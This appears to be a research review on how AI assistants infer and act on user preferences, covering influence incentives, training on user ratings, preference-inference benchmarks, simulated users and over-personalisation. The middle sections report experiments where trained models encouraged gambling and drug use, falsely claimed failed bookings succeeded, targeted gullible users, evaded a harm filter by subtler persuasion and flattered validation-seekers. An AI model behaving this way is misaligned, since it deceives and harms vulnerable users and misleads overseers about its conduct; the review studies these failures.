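Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse the choice between current and original preferences in general terms. They extend the ordinary Markov decision process to a dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP. It adds a cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). The transition function

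T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of each next situation and each next cognitive state together, so an action can change the person as well as the conversation.

In a DR-MDP, unlike an ordinary MDP, the ranking of policies can depend on which cognitive state's reward function is used. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the reward function of every state the person could reach. In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially values seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that step, the total reward for showing him conspiracy theories is positive from the third step.

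Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the assistant with an inaction policy, which always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it makes the probabilities of the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on different than under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive, in their strict sense, if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. The definition is neutral about whether influence is good. If the conspiracy theories were replaced by a course of exercise that Bob dreaded at first but valued later, the numbers could stay the same, yet many people would welcome the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not identify the right objective.

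Carroll and colleagues also examine whether limiting how far ahead the assistant plans would remove the incentive to influence the user. Suppose persuading the story pupil takes a whole lesson and any resulting change is permanent. The tutor then earns nothing in the first lesson and an average of 0.75 in each later one, compared with 0.60 per lesson if it doesn't persuade. The totals are equal over five lessons, and persuading earns more over six or more. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for people with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If influence leads to a higher long-run average reward than leaving the person alone, scoring by current preferences creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

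A short horizon would stop this tutor, but some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click right away but loses the user's trust later, so a recommender that considers only the next click chooses it, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. A developer therefore cannot remove all influence incentives by changing the horizon.

### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ mainly in which preferences they use to judge the assistant's actions.

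| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at each step | Often rewards changing the person |
| Final reward | Those the person holds at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so almost any influence can pay |
| Initial reward | Those the person began with | Can prevent legitimate change, or make the later person miserable |
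| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the assistant | Gives up on helping people do better than that, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, provided that the assistant does not alter how they develop | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, for the next step only | Still rewards influence that pays immediately, and limits what the assistant can do |
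| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Requires a contestable choice, and can still move the person away from those preferences |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could reach | May rule out everything except inaction |

Scoring an assistant by the user's initial preferences can trap people in those preferences, though it may seem safe. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the highest-scoring policy keeps him one, and pulls him back if he starts to change his mind. This scoring is meant to ignore changes in preferences, but it can also cause them. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become one. His preferences then change, and he values every further step as a poet at −10.

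ParetoUD is the most cautious proposal. It accepts a policy only if the policy does at least as well as inaction by the preferences of every cognitive state the person could reach. Among the accepted policies, it picks one that no other improves on for some states without doing worse for others. Suppose a pupil without a tutor would read a textbook, which is worth 0.5 to either type of pupil. A story pupil would prefer a story lesson to the textbook, but could become a hands-on pupil, to whom the story lesson is worth only 0.1, so ParetoUD rejects it. It also rejects the hands-on lesson, which is worth only 0.2 to a story pupil. No random mixture of the two lessons passes either, so the tutor may only hand over the textbook.

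Most existing training resembles one of the riskier objectives. Carroll and colleagues liken training recommenders by reinforcement learning to optimising real-time reward. Standard RLHF resembles optimising final reward, because people compare responses after reading them, so a response can score higher by persuading its reader. Both matches are approximate, and the theory assumes that the assistant knows the person's reward functions and how they change, which no real assistant does. Carroll and colleagues reasonably argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the person's earlier and later preferences still conflict even when the assistant has perfect information.

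### Training on users' ratings

The theory establishes what an optimal policy would do, but training might never find that policy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on simulated users' ratings in four environments:

- In therapy-talk, a user describes a temptation, such as gambling or drugs, and rates a single reply.
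- In booking-assistance, the assistant tries to book a ticket or a table and the booking tool fails, but the user cannot see the error.
- In action-advice, a user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and may then do it.
- In political-questions, a user asks about a contested issue in a way that reveals their own opinion.

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been safety-trained. In each round of training, it took part in 160 conversations per environment. A second language model predicted how the user would rate each reply from 1 to 10. The ten highest-rated and ten lowest-rated conversations served as thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the algorithm trained the model to reply more as it had in the highest-rated conversations and less as it had in the lowest-rated ones.

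When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. In therapy-talk, it encouraged the behaviour users were struggling with. In one conversation, a pharmacist considered selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets, and the model praised the plan as clever. In booking-assistance, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

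Only some of this behaviour involves changing the user. The therapy-talk users already wanted encouragement, so the model exploited an existing preference. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming and distinguish it from tampering, which would alter users' preferences more deeply or lastingly. Action-advice is closer to the tutor's influence incentive. There the model left out the risks, which made users more likely to act, and the simulation gave those who acted a good experience that could raise their later ratings. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that reinforcement learning trains models to win approval than that it trains them to change what people want.

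### How little the model had to infer

In practice, many users would object to a chatbot that encouraged their addiction, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-talk users into "gameable" users, who reward harmful encouragement, and others who do not. The assistant saw notes on each user's character, which described gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating almost everyone else appropriately.

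A follow-up changed the clues, using a population in which half the users were gameable:

- **Favourite colour.** The notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called them gullible.
- **Faint hints.** Without notes, and with only slight differences between the opening messages, the model struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
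- **Identical openings.** When both groups began with the same messages, the model behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with others. About one in five harmful conversations therefore involved someone who would not reward the harm.

None of this required an accurate profile of the whole person. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by four points and lowers anyone else's by five. Encouragement then raises the expected rating if the probability that the user is gameable is above 5/9, or about 0.56. The user's job, goals and interests matter only if they affect that probability.

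The rarer gameable users are, the more evidence a model needs to target them. If half the population is gameable, a clue need only be slightly more than 1.25 times as common among gameable users as among others. If 2 per cent are gameable, it must be about 61 times as common. The notes in the 2 per cent experiment described the relevant trait almost explicitly, while the tests with weaker clues used a population in which half the users were gameable. The favourite colour was irrelevant to the conversation but separated the two groups perfectly. The results therefore show that one informative fact is enough for targeting, but not that a model could pick out a 2 per cent minority from faint hints.

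### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-talk. But they improved scores on safety-related benchmarks, so a developer relying on those scores could wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking-assistance setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy-talk setting, the filter removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the model could still learn to be consistently harmful from the borderline ones that remained.

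Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and they showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2 per cent gameable users. This is expected if the behaviour depends on particular signs that a user is susceptible, because general test questions seldom contain those signs.

Williams and colleagues also asked the model to write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes proposed manipulating users for the users' own good. This seems to be evidence of intent, though the researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the reply.

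### What experiments in 2026 changed

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four environments and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users in each environment were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model behaved toward them than toward the other users. This difference tended to be smaller in larger models in therapy-talk (rank correlation with model size −0.84), but larger in action-advice (+0.81) and political-questions (+0.72).

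The therapy-talk prompts stated that a user was vulnerable, whereas in action-advice the model had to infer it from a validation-seeking writing style. Eshuijs and colleagues changed action-advice step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the link between model size and harm, but the pattern came close to that of therapy-talk only when they also stated users' vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style. They infer that larger models respond more cautiously to explicit warnings but are also better at detecting and exploiting implicit signs. If so, a model's skill at inferring profiles can increase harm.

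The training algorithm also matters. Eshuijs and colleagues used an algorithm that compares five replies to the same message, so a model can only learn harmful behaviour that it already sometimes produces. Williams and colleagues kept the ten best of 160 conversations, so even a rare harmful reply could enter the training data. Safety training makes such replies rarer, and two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful in therapy-talk as the smallest chat models. Models could also raise their simulated ratings safely, since replies that asked the user a question tended to get higher ratings in both advice environments. Reinforcement learning on ratings therefore does not lead every model to manipulate, although these tests covered no model above 14 billion parameters.

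Targeting also requires some way to tell users apart. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when there is no clear sign of which users want validation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the emotional reactions of simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault.

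The original model told 34 per cent of at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. This rate rose by three to four points for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers in the training population, and did not change when the model was trained without such users. The trained model also endorsed posters who were not at fault more often, and it distinguished the two groups at least as well as before, so it had lowered its threshold for agreeing with anyone. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. In the main comparison, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request.

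When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model instead targeted users who wanted validation. It endorsed at least 96 per cent of these posters, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the original model did. Williams and colleagues found similar targeting. The hidden-goal result fits the averaging that Siththaranjan and colleagues predict when reward models lack information about the user. Predictions of the user's goal from the opening message in these conversations had a balanced accuracy of only 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

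Hiding users' traits from the assistant may therefore prevent targeting but leave the incentive to seek approval, which then harms all users. Zhang and colleagues tested mainly one model and one simulator. They also compared six publicly released empathetic chatbots with the models their developers had started from, and five endorsed at-fault posters who had asked for honesty more often than their starting models did. That comparison is weaker evidence about the cause, because the chatbots differ from their starting models in training data, reward and algorithm as well as in the users they learned from.

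## Benchmarks: how accurately models infer profiles, and how well simulated users stand in for people

An assistant can adapt to particular users, whether that helps or harms them, only if it can tell them apart. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with known answers. Typically, a language model plays a user with a hidden preference or goal, and the assistant's score depends on whether it discovers or satisfies that preference or goal. The score also depends on how the model plays the user, so other researchers have compared simulated users with people.

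### Asking about hidden preferences

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives each simulated user a question and one to three hidden preferences. The user answers truthfully but volunteers nothing. The assistant asks one question per turn for up to ten turns. After each reply, it also writes a complete answer outside the conversation, and a judge decides whether that answer satisfies every preference. The test ends successfully once an answer passes. GPT-4o played both the user and the judge. The four assistants were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all small and now old.

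In one test, a user who avoids spicy food wanted restaurant tips for Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then about the style of restaurant, and learned of the preference at turn three by asking about dietary restrictions. Qwen asked about regions of India, local dishes and festivals, and did not ask about dietary restrictions until turn five. Its early questions were too narrow for the answers to rule out many restaurants.

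The table shows the percentage of conversations that succeeded, from the lowest-scoring to the highest-scoring of the four assistants.

| Topic | One preference | Two preferences | Three preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 93–100 | 93–100 | 87–93 |
| Personal finance | 80–87 | 67–83 | 70–87 |
| Pet ownership | 80–93 | 70–87 | 67–73 |
| Restaurants when travelling | 77–90 | 30–67 | 20–67 |
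| Shopping | 53–73 | 33–53 | 17–50 |

Topic affects the scores at least as much as the number of preferences does. Each score comes from only ten users, tested three times, so small differences mean little.

The high medical scores may not mean that the models inferred users' preferences. With three hidden preferences, Mistral succeeded in 93 per cent of medical conversations and averaged 2.3 turns, counting each failure as ten turns. The successful conversations must therefore have averaged about 1.75 questions. Unless users mentioned several preferences in one reply, some answers satisfied preferences that the assistant had never learned.

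The repeated judging also makes success by luck more likely. If a judge had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing each unsuitable answer, independently of the others, an assistant that learned nothing would still succeed in 40 per cent of ten-turn conversations. Tsaknakis and colleagues had three newer Claude models check GPT-4o's judging. By majority vote, GPT-4o had followed its instructions in only 74 per cent of conversations.

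The benchmark also includes 20 Questions, in which the assistant has to identify a hidden object. Success ranged from 62 to 95 per cent when the assistant knew the topic and from 7 to 97 per cent when it did not. GPT-4o-mini's score on fruit fell from 93 to 20 per cent without the topic. An assistant faces the same difficulty in personalisation when it does not know which kinds of preference matter to the user.

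In a third task, the assistant summarises a text for a user with two or three preferences about summaries. With three preferences, success ranged from 44 to 93 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's success on patents rose from 64 to 100 per cent when the simulated user could comment on draft summaries, so the model could write a suitable summary once it knew what the user wanted. In the question-answering task, though, assistants most often erred by neglecting or contradicting a preference they had already discovered, or by applying it only in part.

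### Hints spread over past conversations

In RealPref, the benchmark that Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, built, the assistant cannot ask anything. It receives a long record of earlier conversations and then a new question whose best answer depends on something the user revealed. The benchmark has 100 invented users, each with ten preferences that appear in the record in one of four ways:

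- The user states the preference directly.
- The user mentions it explicitly while discussing something else.
- The user implies it through a rhetorical question, a metaphor or an emotional reaction.
- The user reveals it gradually, by reporting experiences over several sessions.

Claude Sonnet 4 rated each free-text answer from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, alignment with it and general quality. For GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, direct statements led to significantly better answers than passing mentions, and passing mentions led to significantly better answers than either kind of hint. The two kinds of hint did not differ significantly. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only direct statements led to better answers than the other forms. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B showed no consistent differences. Guo and colleagues suggest that the weaker models seldom check for preferences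 when writing free-text answers, so how the user expressed them makes little difference.

The hints themselves were easy to understand. When people saw only the relevant conversations and chose among four answers, they were right 98 per cent of the time for hints of style or emotion and 96 per cent for gradual ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did about as well. The answers were somewhat guessable from the options alone, as Gemini scored 56 per cent without seeing any conversation, compared with 25 per cent by chance. True-or-false questions were much harder to guess, and Gemini still scored at least 95 per cent on them when it saw the right passage.

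When a record of about 37,000 tokens (pieces of words) contained gradual hints, GPT-5 mini answered 82 per cent of true-or-false questions correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 68 per cent. Neither model took the easier test, but both can probably interpret a short passage at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so most of their errors seem to come from failing to find or use the evidence.

The choice of memory system matters most when users hint at their preferences gradually. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of helping Qwen3-235B use a 142,000-token record. One retrieved the five past turns most similar to the new question. The other, Mem0, kept a running summary across sessions. When users stated their preferences directly, the two scored almost equally on awareness (4.45 and 4.48). With gradual hints, retrieval scored 3.70 and Mem0 scored 4.29, probably because no single turn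 contains a preference that the user reveals over several sessions.

Each user also has three preferences that never appear in the record but could be deduced from it. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics might also prefer eco-friendly cleaning products. Models did worse on these unstated preferences. But the "true" preference here is only a plausible guess, since a real buyer of such cosmetics may not care what is in the floor cleaner. An assistant that declines to make that guess has not clearly failed.

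### Identifying a task turn by turn

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* tests whether an assistant can discover the task a user has in mind. For example, the user might want to buy a particular toy excavator for a child but say only "I need something to keep him busy" at first. After each turn, the assistant ranks 15 candidate tasks, the right one and 14 similar ones. The conversation ends when the assistant commits to a task or after 15 turns.

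The researchers score the final ranking as

1.5 × r − 0.02 × T,

where r is 1 if the right task is at the top and 0 if it is at the bottom, and T is the number of turns. Moving the right task up one place adds 1.5/14, or about 0.11, which pays for five more turns. The formula contains no direct penalty for committing early. An assistant that commits too soon loses only the improvement in ranking that further questions would have brought.

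The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. After vague opening requests, the models on average put the right task first in 22 per cent of shopping conversations, 28 per cent of conversations about professional work and 32 per cent of those about command-line work. Guessing would give 7 per cent. The best result was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 61 per cent on command-line tasks.

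GPT-5.4 committed after one or two turns on average in all three settings, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B took six to nine. Their shopping scores were still similar, at 13 and 16 per cent, because Qwen's extra questions did not help it enough.

People did better than models in a small comparison on five products, in which the simulated user began with a clearer request. Fifty participants took the assistant's place and picked the right product 48 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for the median model and 37 per cent for the best model, GLM-5.1. The 11-point gap between people and GLM-5.1 is only slightly larger than its standard error. Results varied greatly by product. Several models always picked the right dog treats, which people did only two times in three, but 13 of the 14 models never picked the right travel mug.

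The researchers then gave the participants' conversations to the models and asked them to guess the product. The median model's accuracy rose to 49.5 per cent, about the same as the participants'. So for these products, the models could interpret the evidence but did not ask the questions needed to get it.

Reinforcement learning on the shopping task helped somewhat, raising Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 15 to 24 per cent and reducing the share of conversations in which it was confident but wrong from 53 to 19 per cent. The trained model's uncertainty, measured by entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.15 during a conversation, while the untrained model's fell by 0.29. An ungrounded reward for falling entropy, like the one that led CURIO's tutor to control its pupils, would therefore have favoured the untrained model.

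### Facts that people reveal by accident

Users also reveal facts about themselves without meaning to. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models real Reddit comments and asked for the writers' attributes, such as location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

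In this study, the correct answers came from human annotators who had read the comments, so the score measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers. It is a poor measure of accuracy on facts that those readers could not work out, or that they and the model got wrong in the same way.

### Which kind of information models recover best

Models recover a preference best when the user has stated it. The most direct evidence comes from RealPref, which tests the same models on stated and implied preferences under the same conditions. Even a very small model can find most stated preferences. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to extract preferences from conversations, and it found 97.5 per cent of those in a labelled test set.

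However, only 38 per cent of the preferences that this model extracted matched the labels. Hao and colleagues accept this because later stages of their system filter out irrelevant entries. A benchmark that checks only whether an answer satisfies the user's hidden preferences would not necessarily penalise false entries in the profile. The F1 score used to train RLPA would penalise them, and for this model it would be only 0.54.

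The place of personal facts in the ranking is uncertain, because the tests differ in nearly every respect.

| Study | What is hidden | What the assistant does | Correct or successful | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsaknakis and colleagues, question answering | One to three preferences | Asks up to ten questions | 17–100% | Not measured |
| Guo and colleagues, gradual hints | One preference | Reads about 37,000 tokens | 82% (GPT-5 mini) | 50% |
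| *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, vague requests | One of 15 tasks | Talks for up to 15 turns | 22–32% (averages) | 7% |
| Staab and colleagues | Personal attributes | Reads old comments | About 85% (GPT-4) | Depends on the attribute |

Facts may well be easier to infer than preferences. Where someone lives affects many things they write, whereas a preference about summaries may leave no trace until somebody asks. But a fair test would have to compare the two using the same models and the same users. The scores may also understate what current assistants can do, because the newest model in the table's first three studies, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, dates from April 2026.

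### How simulated users differ from people

In the benchmark τ-bench, an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or a shop while a language model plays the customer. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and compared them with 31 simulators.

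The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than people did. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and found several likely reasons for it:

- **Too uniform.** Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's, and 49 per cent were polite, compared with 15 per cent.
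- **Too forthcoming.** Simulated customers tended to give names, order numbers and dates at the start. People more often began with an incomplete request.
- **Too cooperative.** When something went wrong, simulated customers tended to try another approach politely. People were more likely to complain.
- **Too positive.** When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey that people completed after each conversation, it rated the agent as far more human-like and said more readily that it would use the agent again.

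Zhou and colleagues combine measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. However, the people were also playing a part, since each followed a written description of a customer, and they may behave differently when pursuing their own goals.

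People's judgements of success also often differed from the results of the benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final state of a database with the expected one. People considered the task successful in 71 per cent of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those that passed.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, used conversations that people had for their own purposes rather than role-playing. Their framework, realsim, contains about 1,000 real conversations with chatbots in 16 domains, such as health, travel and job applications. They told simulated users to pursue the task from each conversation, then compared the simulated conversations with the real ones on eight dimensions, including emotion, feedback and personal disclosure.

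Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told only to act as a human user and 2,102 when given a description of a suitable person, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 also wrote more with such a description. Simulated users mentioned relationships, past activities and plans more often than real users did, and they gave much more positive feedback. These results agree with those of Zhou and colleagues, although the domains and human participants differed.

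### What the differences do to inference

A simulated user who reveals a trait whenever asked makes profiles look easier to learn than they are. In an invented example, half of pupils prefer stories and half prefer hands-on work. Asked directly, simulated pupils state their preference 90 per cent of the time and real pupils 40 per cent, and all other replies are too vague to help. If the tutor guesses after a vague reply, one question identifies the preference of 95 per cent of simulated pupils but only 70 per cent of real ones. The tutor would need five questions to exceed 95 per cent with real pupils, even if each reply were independent of the others. A tutor trained on the simulated pupils would learn to ask only one question.

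Uniform replies cause a different error: they make a classifier overconfident. Suppose that 95 per cent of simulated story pupils choose stories when offered a choice, and 5 per cent of simulated hands-on pupils do, while the figures for real pupils are 70 and 30 per cent. After a pupil has chosen stories twice, a classifier trained on the simulation gives a probability of 0.997 that this is a story pupil. The correct figure for a real pupil is 0.84. As in the polite pupil example, the classifier has a wrong model of how people reply, and here that model comes from the simulator.

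Excessive approval from simulated users has the opposite effect and hides evidence. Suppose real pupils complain about 40 per cent of lessons that don't suit them and 10 per cent of those that do, while simulated pupils complain about 10 and 5 per cent. If the tutor starts with a 0.5 probability that a lesson suits the pupil, a complaint from a real pupil lowers it to 0.20, but one from a simulated pupil lowers it only to 0.33. Simulated pupils also complain less often. In training, the tutor therefore gains a lot by asking pupils questions and little by watching their reactions. With real pupils, who answer vaguely but complain more, it should rely more on reactions.

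These biases work in different directions, so a developer cannot correct a benchmark score by subtracting a fixed amount. The size of the error depends on whether the assistant learns mainly from answers or reactions.

### Where simulators do track human ratings

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) found closer agreement between simulated users and people when they compared assistants with one another. They collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine language models, about half on mathematics problems and half on writing a document. The participants rated the assistants, and the researchers checked whether conversations with simulated users led to similar ratings.

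The researchers measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the assistants in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. With GPT-4o as an ordinary simulated user, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator had a detailed profile of the person it was imitating. Simulation cost less than 3 per cent as much as human evaluation.

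In realsim, by contrast, a description of the person made simulated users wordier and less like real users in length. Liu and colleagues described who the person was, while Dou and colleagues also described how the person wrote, including message length, grammar and willingness to ask for clarification. In tutoring, describing these habits improved the correlation most.

The correlations are for averages over groups of conversations, such as one assistant's ratings on problems of one difficulty, and individual experiences varied widely. Among 34 pairs of people who worked on the same problem with the same tutor, the two people rated the tutor differently in 85 per cent of pairs, and only one reached the right answer in 35 per cent.

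A high rank correlation is also compatible with the inflated success rates in τ-bench, because simulated users could raise every assistant's success rate by 14 percentage points without changing the assistants' order. SimulatorArena therefore gives some support for using simulators to choose between two assistants, but not for treating 90 per cent accuracy with simulated users as an estimate of accuracy with people.

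One comparison, in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, did find similar absolute scores for people and simulated users. Three of the assistants identified the right product 40.9 per cent of the time when people described it and 42.0 per cent of the time when simulated users did, in conversations of about the same length. But the participants knew exactly which product they were describing, so the comparison does not cover users who begin with only a vague idea. The paper also reports that using a different rule for how the simulated user's intent develops changed the scores materially.

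### Attempts to train better simulators

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct GPT-5-mini's known faults as a user simulator with a prompt based on their findings. On 50 tasks, some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Training a simulator on human conversations can make it sound more natural but follow its assigned role less well. UserLM, a model trained to write users' messages, averaged 90 words per conversation in realsim, closer to the real users' average of 150 than any prompted simulator. In the τ-bench study, though, it sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. It scored 62.0 on that study's index, and the other three specialised simulators scored between 46.9 and 67.2. An experiment on hidden profiles needs a simulator that writes like a person and keeps to its profile.

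The simulators in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) are trained to produce a private reaction before each message. The reaction includes a thought, a rating of the assistant from 1 to 5 and a label for whether the user is about to criticise, praise or do neither. The training data came from about 130,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. WildChat doesn't record what those people thought, so Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the reactions from the text of the conversations. It labelled 14 per cent of the users' follow-up messages as criticism and 1 per cent as praise.

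The trained simulators' writing was statistically much closer to real users' writing than that of prompted models. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the trained 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 0.85, compared with 0.51 for a prompted model of the same size. Ordinary training on users' messages, without private reactions, did about as well, scoring 0.86. At the two smaller sizes, the simulators with private reactions were better than prompted models at criticising when real users did, but at 27 billion parameters they were slightly worse.

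Naous and colleagues also used the simulator's ratings as the reward for training an assistant. They report that this worked about as well as using a separate judge and took less than half the computation. The same model produces both the user's messages and the satisfaction ratings, so any mistake it makes about people affects both the conversation and the reward.

Logs like WildChat contain what people wrote but not their profiles. Naous and colleagues gave the simulator a statement of each user's goal, but Gemini had written it from the conversation, so it could include only what the conversation revealed. A simulator can learn from such data how often people complain or change the subject, but not how often someone who prefers stories accepts a hands-on lesson without mentioning that preference. A tutor needs this probability to interpret a pupil's silence.

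## Controlled tests: using a profile too much or in the wrong place

Knowing a user's profile can make an assistant's answer worse, even when the profile is exactly right. Benchmarks for discovering preferences mostly miss this problem because they ask questions for which the profile matters. To detect it, researchers keep the question the same, add or remove information about the user, and compare the answers. Any systematic difference comes from the change in that information.

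### Four ways to misuse a correct profile

A profile should affect an answer only when different user types need different responses. Over-personalisation means using profile information where it is irrelevant or unwanted, or where it makes the answer worse.

Suppose a tutor has a correct profile of a 14-year-old girl who likes stories and campaigns for clean air. It could misuse this profile in four ways:

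- **Irrelevant facts.** She asks how many kilometres there are in three miles. The tutor describes a knight on a three-mile ride, because she loves stories, and gives the number in its last line.
- **Repetition.** She asks about volcanoes on Monday, fractions on Tuesday and the French Revolution on Wednesday. All three explanations feature the same superhero.
- **Agreement because of who she is.** She asks whether electric cars really cause no pollution at all. The tutor says yes, as a clean-air campaigner would know. It would have told another pupil about power stations and tyre dust.
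- **Stereotyped gap-filling.** She asks for an idea for a science project. The tutor suggests making lip balm, although she has never mentioned cosmetics. It would have suggested a rocket to a boy with the same interests.

Irrelevant facts and repetition are mostly annoying, but agreeing with the user can leave her with a false belief. In the science project example, the tutor acts on a preference that is not in her profile.

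An assistant can reasonably fill some gaps in a user's profile, since its beliefs have to start from a prior. But always acting on the most likely guess exaggerates small differences between groups. Suppose 55 per cent of girls and 45 per cent of boys would rather do a chemistry project than build a rocket. A tutor that goes by what most girls or most boys prefer will suggest chemistry to every girl and rockets to every boy. A 10-point difference in taste becomes a 100-point difference in recommendations, and 45 per cent of pupils get the project they like less. Asking each pupil would avoid most of these errors.

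### Questions that tempt an assistant to use its memory

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy. It builds on LoCoMo, a collection of long, multi-session conversations between people, and treats one speaker as the user and the other as the assistant. A language model extracted a profile and favourite topics for each of 20 users. Another model then wrote questions designed to provoke over-personalisation, and 1,700 of these remain in the benchmark.

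Some of the 418 irrelevance questions have nothing to do with the profile, as when a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. The others, called baiting questions, only seem related to it. For example, a basketball player asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover. The 400 sycophancy questions contain a false fact, an extreme value judgement or an invented memory, such as a year abroad that the user never mentioned. The remaining 882 questions test whether answers to different questions on related topics are too similar.

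To build OP-Bench, annotators compared an answer written with memory to one written without it, and kept a question only if the answer with memory was inappropriate by comparison. The benchmark's scores can help compare memory systems, but because of this selection they do not estimate how often memory makes answers worse in ordinary conversations.

Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and three sizes of Qwen3, each without memory and with four memory systems. One system, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), looks up similar past passages, while the other three, Mem0, MemU and MemOS, extract and organise memories in advance. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, on a scale where 100 means no over-personalisation. The average weights irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy equally, and includes some sycophancy questions that the table omits. The last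 column shows how well the same model answered LoCoMo's own questions about past conversations.

| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Baiting questions | Repetition | False facts | Average | Recall on LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 81.0 | 83.1 | – |
| RAG | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 38.6 | 56.0 | 48.7 |
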